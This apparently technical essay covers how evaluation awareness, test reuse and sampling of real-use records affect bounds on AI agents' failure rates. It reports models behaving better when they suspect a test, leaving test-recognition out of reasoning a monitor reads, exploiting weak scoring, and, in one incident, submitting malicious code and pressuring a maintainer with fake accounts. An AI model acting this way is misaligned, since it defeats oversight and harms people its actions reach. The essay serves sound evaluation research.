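Published figures on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, describe three different quantities: how often the model writes that it is in a test, how often its internal activity represents the situation as one, and how much its behaviour changes as a result. The developer's bound depends only on the change in behaviour. If the agent's failure rate in tests is g times its failure rate in real use, 10,000 clean runs give an upper bound of 0.03%/g on the failure rate in real use. The 3/(nu) bound is the case where g equals u. An agent that never writes that it is in a test could still have a g of 0.01, which would make the bound 3%.

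### Counting what models say

Testers usually measure stated awareness by having another language model search the transcripts for mentions of a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that the safety lab Apollo Research first noticed spontaneous mentions in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases. In an experimental OpenAI model, the rate rose from 2% early in reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) to 20.6% late in the training. When Apollo and OpenAI trained models not to scheme, they filtered out training examples that showed awareness, but awareness still increased.

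The rate also depends on which tests the researchers count. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites an Apollo report that found reasoning about evaluation in up to a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs on scheming tests.

A model that reasons about grading does not necessarily believe it is being tested. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) study models' reasoning about how someone will reward, grade or oversee their work. Models can also reason this way in real use. They report on OpenAI's alignment blog that such reasoning increased in alignment tests, capability tests and games while OpenAI trained o3 and newer models for capability.

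The UK AI Security Institute's case study of April 2026 shows how much the measured rate of test recognition depends on the counting rule. Souly and colleagues used a language model to play the user and simulate the tools. If the tested model voiced suspicion, this evaluator could return to an earlier point and try again, so one scenario could have several branches. The researchers measured whether the tested model mentioned a test in any branch, whether it did so in the last branch, and the average across branches. A scenario in which it mentioned a test in only the first two of three branches would score 1, 0 and two-thirds respectively.

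The researchers' counts include passing mentions, and models often mentioned a test but later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real. GPT-5 had a rate of zero, but the researchers could not read its reasoning.

Training can also teach a model not to mention that it recognises a test. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Anthropic accidentally rewarded or penalised the written reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 in about 7.8% of training episodes, which may have taught the models to leave out thoughts that would look bad to a monitor. A fall in the rate of stated awareness is therefore hard to interpret. Forkast reports that Apollo found stated awareness in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% from a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or recognised as many and mentioned fewer.

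Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, checked whether models still behaved differently in tests when mentions of a test were removed from their written reasoning. Their models, like the one described earlier, had learned to add type hints more often in tests. They resampled the reasoning to remove every mention of a test that their detector could find. Type hints were still more common in tests, by 7 percentage points in their main model and 65 in a smaller one.

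### Asking a model to tell tests from real use

In 2025, Needham and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of how well models recognise tests. They collected 1,000 transcripts of tests and real use from 61 sources and asked nine leading models to identify which were tests. They scored each model by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Li and colleagues report that the best model scored 0.83 overall and that scores reached 0.95 on agent transcripts. The human baseline was 0.92.

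An AUROC also gives a lower limit on the distinguishing advantage, A. At any cut-off score, the share of test transcripts above it exceeds the share of real ones by at most A. Adding this up over all cut-offs shows that

A ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUROC)).

An AUROC of 0.83 therefore requires an advantage of at least 0.42, and an AUROC of 0.95 requires at least 0.68. At these levels, the general limit allows failure rates in tests and real use to differ by 42 percentage points or more, so it cannot help a developer who needs to rule out failure rates of a fraction of a percent.

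Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies scored highest in its family. Li and colleagues also found two sources of error in the method, one of which was using the same questions for every model. Needham and colleagues had chosen five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and used them for all the models. Choosing questions separately for each model raised the AUROC by up to 0.08, so a fixed set can understate a model's ability to recognise tests.

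The other error comes from the model that wrote the transcripts. Li and colleagues had six models judge real transcripts from all six. Every model rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the most like real use, and which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variance in the ratings. A model may therefore seem to detect real use when it is partly responding to another model's writing style.

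The method relies on honest answers, and Li and colleagues say that nobody has tested this assumption. The method also measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, but a model that can do this may never consider the question while it works.

Souly and colleagues separated clues in the simulated environment from clues in the task. The models that could barely tell simulated coding work from real work could still recognise the scenarios that offered a chance to sabotage research, often because these were more sensitive than the institute's real work. If a model met equally sensitive tasks in real use, it would probably suspect a test there too, so the test would still represent its behaviour. A developer can therefore leave a clue in a test if the clue is about as common in real use.

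### Reading a model's internal activity

A probe measures internal awareness without asking the model anything. Researchers record a model's activity on pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they describe a test or real use. The average difference in activity gives a direction, and the probe scores a new prompt by how far the model's activity lies along it. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues) used probes on 15 open models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that awareness increased with size according to a power law.

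A probe may respond to the format of a prompt, and it can detect information that the model never uses. Heidari and colleagues found little relation between probe scores and whether models mentioned tests. The correlation was below 0.19 in all six models they tested, and in four of them it was no higher than the highest correlation for random directions. The correlations were low partly because the models rarely mentioned tests. The model that mentioned them most often did so in about 6% of its answers, and even a probe that ranked all of those answers above the rest would have a correlation of only about 0.4.

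Anthropic has also trained a language model to describe another model's internal activity in words. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, this method produced descriptions of a simulated safety evaluation when Claude Mythos Preview's written reasoning gave no sign of an evaluation. These descriptions may contain invented details, because a language model writes them. Anthropic found some form of awareness of being tested in 7.6% of the turns in its behavioural audits of Mythos Preview, most of it unstated.

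### System cards that give prevalence without effect

Anthropic tried to measure how often awareness of being tested affected the actions of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected this awareness to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

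cheema's complaint is that Anthropic's system card, the safety report published with the model, gives almost no information about the direction or size of the effect. The objection is sound. Suppose an audit finds misconduct in 1% of transcripts, and awareness shapes a choice in 43%. If awareness prevented misconduct in every one of those 43%, the rate without awareness could be as high as 44%. If it changed only the wording of replies, the rate would still be 1%. If it caused all the misconduct, perhaps because the model thought that nothing in the scenario was real, the rate would be zero.

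Comparing the transcripts that show awareness with those that don't would not establish whether awareness affects misconduct. The most artificial scenarios may also offer the strongest temptations, so the two groups could differ in misconduct even if awareness has no effect.

The 43% is also not comparable with other published figures. The 7.6% for Mythos Preview is a share of turns, and a transcript has many turns. If each turn independently had a 7.6% chance of showing awareness, about 55% of ten-turn transcripts would show it at least once. The 43% that Apollo found for GPT-5.5 is based on statements, which may not have influenced anything.

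Apollo tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 but could not complete its assessment, because the model very often showed awareness of being tested and the effect of that awareness on its behaviour was unknown. Apollo did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

### Editing reasoning and internal activity

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo measured how awareness of being tested affects models' behaviour by editing their written reasoning. Covert misbehaviour became more common when they removed a model's reasoning about being in a test and let it continue, and less common when they inserted such reasoning from other transcripts into runs that had none.

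Hobbhahn gives no effect sizes for these experiments but calls the change statistically clear, and says that awareness did not fully determine the behaviour. The models may still have recognised the tests after the text was removed, as seems to have happened in Montoya and colleagues' experiment. In that case, the true effect could be larger than the measured one.

Steering, which changes internal activity directly, can have the opposite problem. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) identified the 5,000 neurons whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and the rest of the reasoning, then fixed each neuron at its average outside those sentences. Stated awareness, which had ranged from 12.6% to 51.8% across models and benchmarks, fell to at most 1.4%. Doing the same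 with randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

In one model, QwQ-32B, refusals of harmful requests also fell, but the missing statements of test awareness explained only 4% to 10% of the fall. The same neurons also contributed directly to refusal. When Feng and colleagues preserved that contribution, about half of the lost refusals returned, although stated awareness remained suppressed. Recognition of the test can therefore account for at most about half of the original fall, and a developer who attributed all of it to recognition would overestimate the effect.

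A model's behaviour can also depend on what kind of test it thinks it is in. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examines the reasoning of Qwen3-32B on potentially harmful requests. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it thought the user was testing its limits. This is an association, since the requests themselves may have led to both the belief and the response. If both beliefs are common, the average effect across all statements of awareness could be close to zero even if each belief has a large effect.

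### Adding or removing a cue in the prompt

A tester can also change the prompt, which requires no access to the model's internal activity. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with the sentence "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% of runs with it. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%.

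The result bears directly on Mythos 5.2, because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). If the developer's agent responded to recognition in the same way and recognised every test, g would be 7/34, or about 0.2, and the bound for real use would rise from 0.03% to about 0.15%. With Fable 5.1's rates, the bound would hardly change.

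peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative. Because such experiments are expensive, peralice tested only the sentence that had seemed most revealing in earlier work, in an environment where the model was known to cheat. peralice also dropped the original title, which called the model paranoid. On a flawed programming task that nobody had designed as a trap, Fable 5.2 still exploited the scoring. It also seemed to lie and exploit weak scoring about as much as Claude Opus 5.5. Its restraint may be limited to traps that it can easily identify.

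Models can behave worse when a prompt looks like a test. Xiong and colleagues rewrote test prompts to look more like ordinary messages while keeping their meaning. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that deceptive answers fell by about 25% on average and honest answers rose by about 13%. A test would therefore overstate how deceptive these models are in ordinary use. But the rewritten prompts were also shorter and less structured, so part of the change may be unrelated to whether the models recognised a test.

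Other evidence suggests that recognising a test often changes a model's behaviour little. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that statements of awareness had little effect, and Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on it vary independently. By contrast, Bharadwaj summarises work by Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute in which newer open models stated awareness more often, which made them look safer than they were. These findings are compatible if the effect varies between models and tasks, so a developer cannot assume that an effect measured in one model applies to another.

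The UK institute's own incident is important contrary evidence. In its cybersecurity test of July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that when the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the attack rate did not fall. This counts against one possible explanation, that the model thought the target was simulated and nobody could be harmed. Asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful.

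This suggests that the attacks did not depend on the model believing the target was simulated, although the model may not have believed what the institute told it. In the replay, newer Claude models attacked less often and said more often that they were in a test. They could have attacked less because they behave better in general or because they recognise tests better, and the replay does not show how much each contributed.

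### Estimating the effect with paired runs

The developer could measure the effect of a cue by writing two versions of each scenario that differ in one sentence, such as a statement that the task belongs to a benchmark. The developer would run each version once, in random order, and restore the environment before each run. Whoever scores the results should not know which version produced them. New scenarios are better than repeats, which add little information.

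The extra sentence might work as a reminder to follow the rules even if it does not affect whether the model recognises the test. A third version should therefore contain a neutral sentence of similar length, such as "This task belongs to a project on office software." If both sentences change behaviour equally, recognition is probably not the reason.

Let a be the failure rate without the cue and b the rate with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

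7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

runs. The table gives approximate results, treating all the runs as independent.

| Failure rate without the cue | Failure rate with the cue | Runs of each version |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | 7% | 32 |
| 57% | 53% | 2,400 |
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,300 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 800 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 |

An effect as large as Fable 5.2's is easy to detect, but distinguishing a difference as small as Fable 5.1's from chance takes about 2,400 runs of each version. Pairing results by scenario reduces the number of runs needed when a scenario's two results tend to agree. If their correlation is 0.5, detecting a fall from 10% to 5% takes about 230 scenarios instead of 430.

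The fifth row shows the earlier example of an agent that fails in 1% of real runs and 0.01% of recognised tests. About 800 runs of each version would usually expose this agent, even though it can pass 10,000 ordinary tests. This works only if the agent mistakes the version without the cue for real use.

If the agent already recognises some tests without the cue, the experiment underestimates the effect of recognition. Let s₀ be the share of runs it recognises without the cue and s₁ the share with it. If the cue affects behaviour only through recognition, and recognition has the same effect in both versions, then

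a − b = (s₁ − s₀) × (failure rate when unrecognised − failure rate when recognised).

Suppose Fable 5.2 recognised 40% of the runs without the sentence and 90% of those with it. Recognition would then have risen by only 50 points while the failure rate fell by 27, so recognition itself would lower the failure rate by 54 points. The model would cheat in 55.6% of unrecognised runs and 1.6% of recognised ones. The ratio k would be about 0.03 instead of the 0.2 from a direct comparison. For an agent that recognises every test, the developer's bound would be about 1% instead of 0.15%.

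Measurements of stated and internal awareness help to estimate s₀ and s₁. If the two shares are equal, the cue has not changed how often the model recognises the test, so equal failure rates cannot show whether recognition affects behaviour. The UK institute's replay would have this weakness if the model ignored the statement that the target was real.

Estimating k takes more runs than detecting an effect. If 100 runs of each version produced 34 and 7 failures, the 95% range for the ratio of the two rates would be about 0.10 to 0.44. The developer should use the lower end, which gives a bound of about 0.31% for an agent that recognises every test with the cue and none without it. About 360 runs of each version would raise the lower end to about two-thirds of the estimate.

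A developer who wants to claim that recognition makes no important difference needs even larger samples. If the true failure rate is 10% in both versions, the developer needs about 3,850 runs of each to have an 80% chance of showing that the cue changes the rate by less than two percentage points. A small experiment that finds no significant difference does not support the developer's claim.

Deletions are too rare in the original scenarios to compare, so the developer could write new ones that tempt the agent into deleting data in about 10% of runs without the cue. Running three versions of each of 430 such scenarios would take 1,290 runs. The developer would then have to assume that recognition has the same proportional effect in ordinary work as in these scenarios. That assumption may not hold, since Fable 5.2 mostly avoided the obvious trap when told about the benchmark but still exploited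 the ordinary programming task.

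## Reusing a test after the system has been changed to pass it

Even an agent that has no memory and cannot recognise tests can end up fitted to one, because its developer remembers the results. Suppose that before the 10,000 clean runs, an earlier version of the agent deleted data in several of the 500 scenarios. The developer kept rewriting its instructions, retraining it and rerunning the same scenarios until a version passed.

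If the first version had passed all 500 scenarios, counting each scenario once, the result would have put an upper bound of 0.6% on its failure rate in new scenarios. The same result from the last version is weaker evidence, because the developer would have kept going until some version passed. Suppose the changes only alter which scenarios fail, and every version still fails in 0.6% of new ones. Each version then has about a 5% chance of passing all 500. If the developer tries 20 versions and their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The methods for stopping a test early do not correct this, because they cover a single series of runs and the developer has discarded the series that failed.

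A holdout is test material that developers keep out of training. A system's score on the holdout is unbiased as long as nothing about the system depends on it. Adaptive reuse means using the same holdout again after its earlier results have influenced the system or the next question.

### A score of 60% on coin flips

Adaptive reuse can produce a good score where there is nothing to learn. Suppose a holdout has 1,000 items, each with a yes-or-no label decided by a coin flip. No predictor can be right about new items more than half the time on average. A developer who does not know this takes three steps:

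1. Write 100 predictors that guess at random, and score each one on the holdout.
2. Invert every predictor that scored below half, so that it answers yes where it answered no.
3. Combine all 100 predictors by majority vote.

A random predictor's score typically differs from 50% by about 1.6 percentage points. After the inversions, every score is at least 50%, and the average is about 51.3%. So on each item, an average of about 51.3 of the 100 votes are correct, with a typical scatter of 5. The majority is therefore right about 60% of the time on these items, compared with 50% on new ones.

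A single predictor scored once would have had less than a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching 60%. Picking the best of the 100 predictors would have given a score of about 54%. The rest of the false improvement comes from combining many small chance deviations in the same direction. With k predictors and n items, the excess over 50% is roughly √(k/n)/π when k is much smaller than n. Combining 400 predictors would give a score of about 69%.

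The developer adapted only once, when deciding how to combine the predictors. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) gives a similar example, in which an analyst checks whether each of many attributes is positive or negative on average and then adds them into one model. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes an older version known as Freedman's paradox, in which a relationship in pure noise passes a standard significance test because the analyst chose the variables using the same data.

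A developer who keeps every change that seems to reduce failures on the same scenarios does something similar. Each change may seem to help only by chance, and these apparent benefits add up in the test but not in real use.

### How the error grows with the number of questions

A question here is a request for an average over the holdout, such as the failure rate of one version. The table shows how the largest error among k answers grows with k for a holdout of n items, leaving out constants and smaller factors.

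| How the developer asks | Largest error | Extra items needed to go from 100 to 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| All questions fixed in advance | √(log k / n) | 2 times as many |
| Each question may depend on earlier exact answers | Up to √(k/n) | 100 times as many |
| Each question may depend on earlier answers, which contain noise | About k^(1/4)/√n | 10 times as many |

If the questions are fixed in advance, the chance that a given answer is badly wrong falls exponentially with the number of test items, n. The chance that at least one of k answers is badly wrong is at most k times as large, and adding a few more items offsets that increase.

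The second row gives the worst-case error, which the coin-flip example matches up to a constant factor. A developer could get about the same error by dividing the holdout into k parts and using a new part for each question. Reusing all the items for every question may therefore be no better than using each item once.

The third row comes from a line of work that Dwork and colleagues began. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and Smith, 2015) tightened the first bounds and extended them to more general questions. The survey *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) gives the number of items needed for an error of α as roughly √k/α², which is the same relationship solved for n.

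### Why noisy answers help

Less accurate answers can lead to more accurate conclusions, although this seems odd. In the coin-flip example, the developer used each score only to see whether a predictor was above or below half, and scores typically differed from half by 1.6 points. If random noise of about 5 points is added to each score the developer receives, the developer makes many wrong choices about which predictors to invert, and the majority vote scores only about 53% on the holdout. However, each answer is then typically wrong by 5 points, so the noise is worthwhile only when there are many questions.

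The general theory uses differential privacy, which researchers developed to let analysts study a database without learning about the individuals in it. A method of answering questions is differentially private if replacing any one item in the data changes the probability of each possible answer by only a small factor. Anything a developer builds from such answers also has this property, because further work on the answers can't recover information they don't contain. The developer can still learn what is true of the items in general, but can't fit the system closely to the particular items in the holdout.

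Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, turned this into an algorithm called Thresholdout. The developer has free access to a training set but can reach the holdout only through the algorithm, which handles each question as follows:

1. It computes the answer on the training set and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds noise, it returns the training answer.
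3. Otherwise, it returns the holdout answer with noise added and reduces a fixed budget by one.
4. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

A developer whose systems do just as well on the holdout as in training learns only that the two scores match. The number of questions the developer can ask can therefore grow exponentially with n, the size of the holdout, as long as the developer overfits fewer than roughly n² times.

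Dwork and colleagues tried Thresholdout on 10,000 training items and 10,000 holdout items, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. Their simulated analyst selected attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined them into a classifier. With 500 attributes, the classifier scored over 63% on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50%. When the analyst used Thresholdout with a threshold of 4 points, the reported accuracy was within about 4 points of the true accuracy. In a second experiment, where 20 attributes were related to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

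These experiments used less noise than the proof requires. At ordinary sizes, the proven guarantee needs a very large holdout set. For 100 questions, ten instances of overfitting and an error of 5 points with 95% confidence, it takes about 55 million holdout items. Simple splitting, which gives each question its own new items, would take about 166,000. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the constants in the proof for direct use, but *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2020) found that even much better constants beat simple splitting only when both the dataset and the number of rounds are large.

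Rogers and colleagues propose a method in which the analyst guesses each answer and its margin of error by any method, and the holdout is used only to check the guess. A correct guess has little effect on later margins, but a failed check widens them. In their experiments, this improved on the worst-case bounds by orders of magnitude and outperformed splitting the data at modest sample sizes.

Noise is less useful to the developer in the example. Noise of even one percentage point would swamp a failure rate of 0.03%.

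*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient method can give valid answers to slightly more than n³ adaptive questions about a test of n items. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered the limit to about n², which is close to the number that methods can handle by adding noise to their answers. If the items have enough attributes, this limit holds even with unlimited computing power.

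Both proofs construct an analyst who already knows the distribution of the data. This analyst uses the answers to work out which items are in the holdout, then asks a question for which those items are unrepresentative. With 500 scenarios, n² is 250,000 questions, which is more than a human developer will ask, although an automated search over versions might ask that many.

### Counting what the developer could have learned

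The developer can keep most of the original bound by learning less from each test. Suppose the developer learns only whether each version passed or failed, and stops at the first pass. A fifth round then happens only if the first four versions all failed. The developer's choices can depend on the scenarios only through these results, so the fifth version is the same whichever scenarios produced them. A plan for k rounds therefore contains only k versions, each effectively fixed in advance. Random choices during training do not change this if they are unrelated to the holdout.

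If each unacceptable version has a probability of at most a/k of passing, the probability that any of them passes is at most a. In the formula for the upper bound, ln(1/a) becomes ln(k/a):

U ≈ ln(k/a)/n.

With a = 5% and 500 scenarios, allowing for 20 rounds raises the bound from 0.6% to 1.2%, and allowing for 1,000 rounds raises it only to 2.0%.

This is a simple case of the description-length bound that Dwork and colleagues prove in their paper on holdout reuse. If the answers could have taken N different forms, the probability of a misleading result is at most N times what it would be for a system fixed in advance. N grows rapidly when the developer sees more than a pass or a fail. The table shows the resulting 95% bounds on the failure rate in new scenarios when the developer allows for a given number of rounds and stops at the first pass.

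| What the developer learns after a failed round | 1 round | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the version failed | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| How many of the 500 scenarios failed | 0.6% | 1.8% | 5.4% | 22% |
| Which scenarios failed | 0.6% | 50% | 94% | Nearly 100% |

The lower rows give bounds that hold even under the worst possible use of the information, not estimates of the failure rate. A developer who fixes a general fault after reading one failed scenario may have made the agent much safer, but the bound is the same as for a change that helps only in that scenario. The bound is lower when the number of possible failures is limited. If the developer agrees in advance to discard the test when more than five scenarios fail, learning which ones failed in the first of two rounds gives a bound of about 5.7% instead of 50%.

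In practice, the developer has to see what went wrong to fix it. A second set of scenarios can be used for this as often as the developer likes. The developer could also write 500 new scenarios for every round and read all the old ones. This gives the bounds in the first row but does not improve on them, because each of the 20 attempts is still a chance to pass by luck.

The number of rounds must include every version the developer tried, and the developer must set the maximum before starting. A developer who can't set a maximum can allow an error probability of a/[i(i + 1)] in round i. However many rounds there are, these probabilities add up to no more than a. For a version that passes in round 20, the bound is then 1.8%.

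### What the replications of 2019 found

In practice, reuse has often done less harm than the worst case allows. By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran a wide range of earlier models on them.

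Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images. Recht and colleagues divided this drop into the effect of adaptation to the old test, the effect of a difference in kind between the old and new images, and chance. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, chance could account for only about one point.

To tell whether adaptation or harder images explained the drop, Recht and colleagues compared models of different ages. Later models had more opportunity to adapt to the old test, so adaptation should have made their scores fall further on the new one. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and the better ones usually lost less. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. Selecting only the easiest new images also brought the ImageNet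 scores almost back to their original level. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that adaptation was an unlikely explanation.

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) concludes that continuing to improve on the old test seemed to be the best way to do well on the new one. This is reassuring about how models rank, but less so about how often they fail. The best CIFAR-10 model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% on the old test to 4.5% on the new one, even though researchers had chosen the new images to be as similar as possible to the old ones.

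Competitions on the website Kaggle provided a more direct test. Competitors see their score on a public part of the test data each time they submit, while a private part decides the final ranking. In most competitions the data is split at random, so a difference between the two scores mainly reflects adaptation and chance. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, also 2019) compared the scores in 120 competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting. Among the top submissions, the effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy.

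Among the exceptions, one competition had a public test set of only 90 items. Another had about 4,000 brain recordings from just seven people, so its effective number of independent tests was probably far smaller. In a third, the public and private parts were not a proper random split. In many competitions, large gaps between public and private scores were also more common than chance would produce, especially among the best submissions. With hundreds of thousands of test items, however, even a tiny gap is statistically significant.

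Researchers have offered several explanations for why the damage was so small. Feldman and Hardt (2019) showed in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that the worst case is milder when there are many possible labels. A wrong answer reveals the right one when there are only two labels, which is why inverting bad predictors works, but it rules out just one of 1,000. For 100 questions on 10,000 items, their formula gives a worst-case error about a tenth as large with 1,000 labels as with two, ignoring constants. Rogers and colleagues point to work on analysts who adapt only in limited ways, and to better bounds for models that resemble one another. A hundred similar models make similar mistakes, so their scores reveal less about the holdout than those of a hundred unrelated models.

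These findings are only limited reassurance for the developer. Kaggle competitors saw only their overall scores on the public part, while the developer read the failed scenarios. Also, an error of half a percentage point hardly matters for a classifier with 80% accuracy, but it is about 17 times the developer's 0.03% bound.

Language models later raised a different problem, because their developers can train them on the kind of task in a benchmark without using its questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this "training on the test task" and do not regard it as misconduct. In work presented in 2025, they argued that one family of models may seem better than another only because its developers did more of this training. They proposed training all the models on the same relevant data before comparing them. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), Hardt describes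 another problem with benchmarks, which is that researchers may come to build models that exploit quirks in the data.

### Choosing by a test and training on it

Training on a test can give the system far more information about the test than choosing among finished versions does. Choosing one of 100 finished versions conveys less than seven bits, and the ln(k/a) correction accounts for this choice if the developer made all the versions without using the test. Training on the scenarios can adjust billions of weights to fit each scenario. No correction of this kind gives a useful bound in that case, because the system may have learned the right response to every scenario without learning anything that applies elsewhere.

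Training on new cases that resemble the test lies between the two. The test items remain unseen, so a good score is valid evidence about other cases of that type. But it may no longer be evidence about the broader behaviour the developer wrote the test to measure.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from Anthropic. The tests place a model in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average. The researchers generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not misbehave, but this reduced the rate only to 15%. Training on transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics reduced the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three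 times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%.

Yet training on such dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of failures. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it. The model may have learned to recognise this sort of trap, or only how to behave in it, and the test score would fall in either case.

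Training of this kind can greatly weaken a bound. If an agent at first failed equally often in tests and in real use, training might cut its failure rate in tests from 22% to 1% without changing its failure rate in real use. The developer's 0.03% bound for tests would then support a bound of only about 0.66% for real use.

A different set of training data worked better. In these conversations, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the assistant gives a careful answer in line with Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. The assistant faces no dilemma itself and takes no actions. About 3 million tokens (pieces of text) of this data improved the test result as much as about 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test, and the model trained on it also did best overall on an older version of the audits. Answer quality mattered a great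 deal. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

The released models show a similar contrast. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations very different from those dilemmas, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

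Kutasov and colleagues reused their test to compare many sets of training data, scoring each on the same three dilemmas. Choosing the best of a few dozen sets this way is unlikely to explain a fall from 22% to about 1%, and the audits gave separate support for the advice data. A low score after training on advice was evidence that good behaviour had carried over to a new kind of situation, while the same score after training on similar dilemmas showed mainly that the model could handle more of them.

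A developer who reports a clean result should therefore say what the training data had in common with the test and how many versions came before. The developer also needs at least one test that was not used to train the system or to choose between versions. Kutasov and colleagues could use the audits for this purpose only as long as nobody trained a model to pass them. Private tests drawn at random from real use are harder to train for, because developers do not know which cases will appear.

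## Drawing checks at random from real use

Every bound on real use so far has relied on an assumption about the agent, such as how often it recognises a test. The developer can avoid such assumptions by letting the agent work for customers, recording every run, and inspecting a random sample of the records. The randomness comes from the developer's draw, so the result doesn't depend on how the agent adapts.

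### Counting the samples that miss every failure

Suppose customers have completed N runs and K of them were failures. The developer doesn't know K, but it can no longer change. The developer draws m of the runs in such a way that every set of m runs has the same chance of selection. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, there are C(N, m) possible sets, and C(N − K, m) of them contain no failure. The probability of a clean sample is therefore

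C(N − K, m) / C(N, m).

With ten runs, two failures and three draws, 56 of the 120 possible sets contain no failure, so the probability is 47%.

The ratio is a product of m factors, one for each draw. The first is (N − K)/N, the share of runs without a failure. Each later factor is slightly smaller, because drawing a clean run lowers the share of clean runs among those left. The probability of a clean sample is therefore at most (1 − K/N)^m. This is the formula for independent runs with K/N in place of the failure rate, so after a clean sample the developer can say with 95% confidence that at most about 3/m of all N runs failed.

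If 3,000 records contain no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. For a million customer runs, that means at most about 1,000 deleted data without permission. One failure in the sample would raise the bound to 0.16%, and two would raise it to 0.21%. The total number of runs hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it. If the 3,000 records with no failures came from only 6,000 runs, the bound would be four failures, or 0.07%.

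The agent may remember earlier runs, fail in clusters or behave well whenever it suspects a test. All of this affects K, but K is fixed before the draw. For the earlier agent that fails in 0.01% of test runs and 1% of real ones, 3,000 random records from real use would contain about 30 deletions, and the chance of finding none is less than one in a trillion.

### When the judge misses failures

The bound assumes that whoever inspects the records recognises every failure. If the judge, a person or a language model, catches only a share s of them, a random record reveals a failure with probability sK/N, and the bound becomes

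3/(ms).

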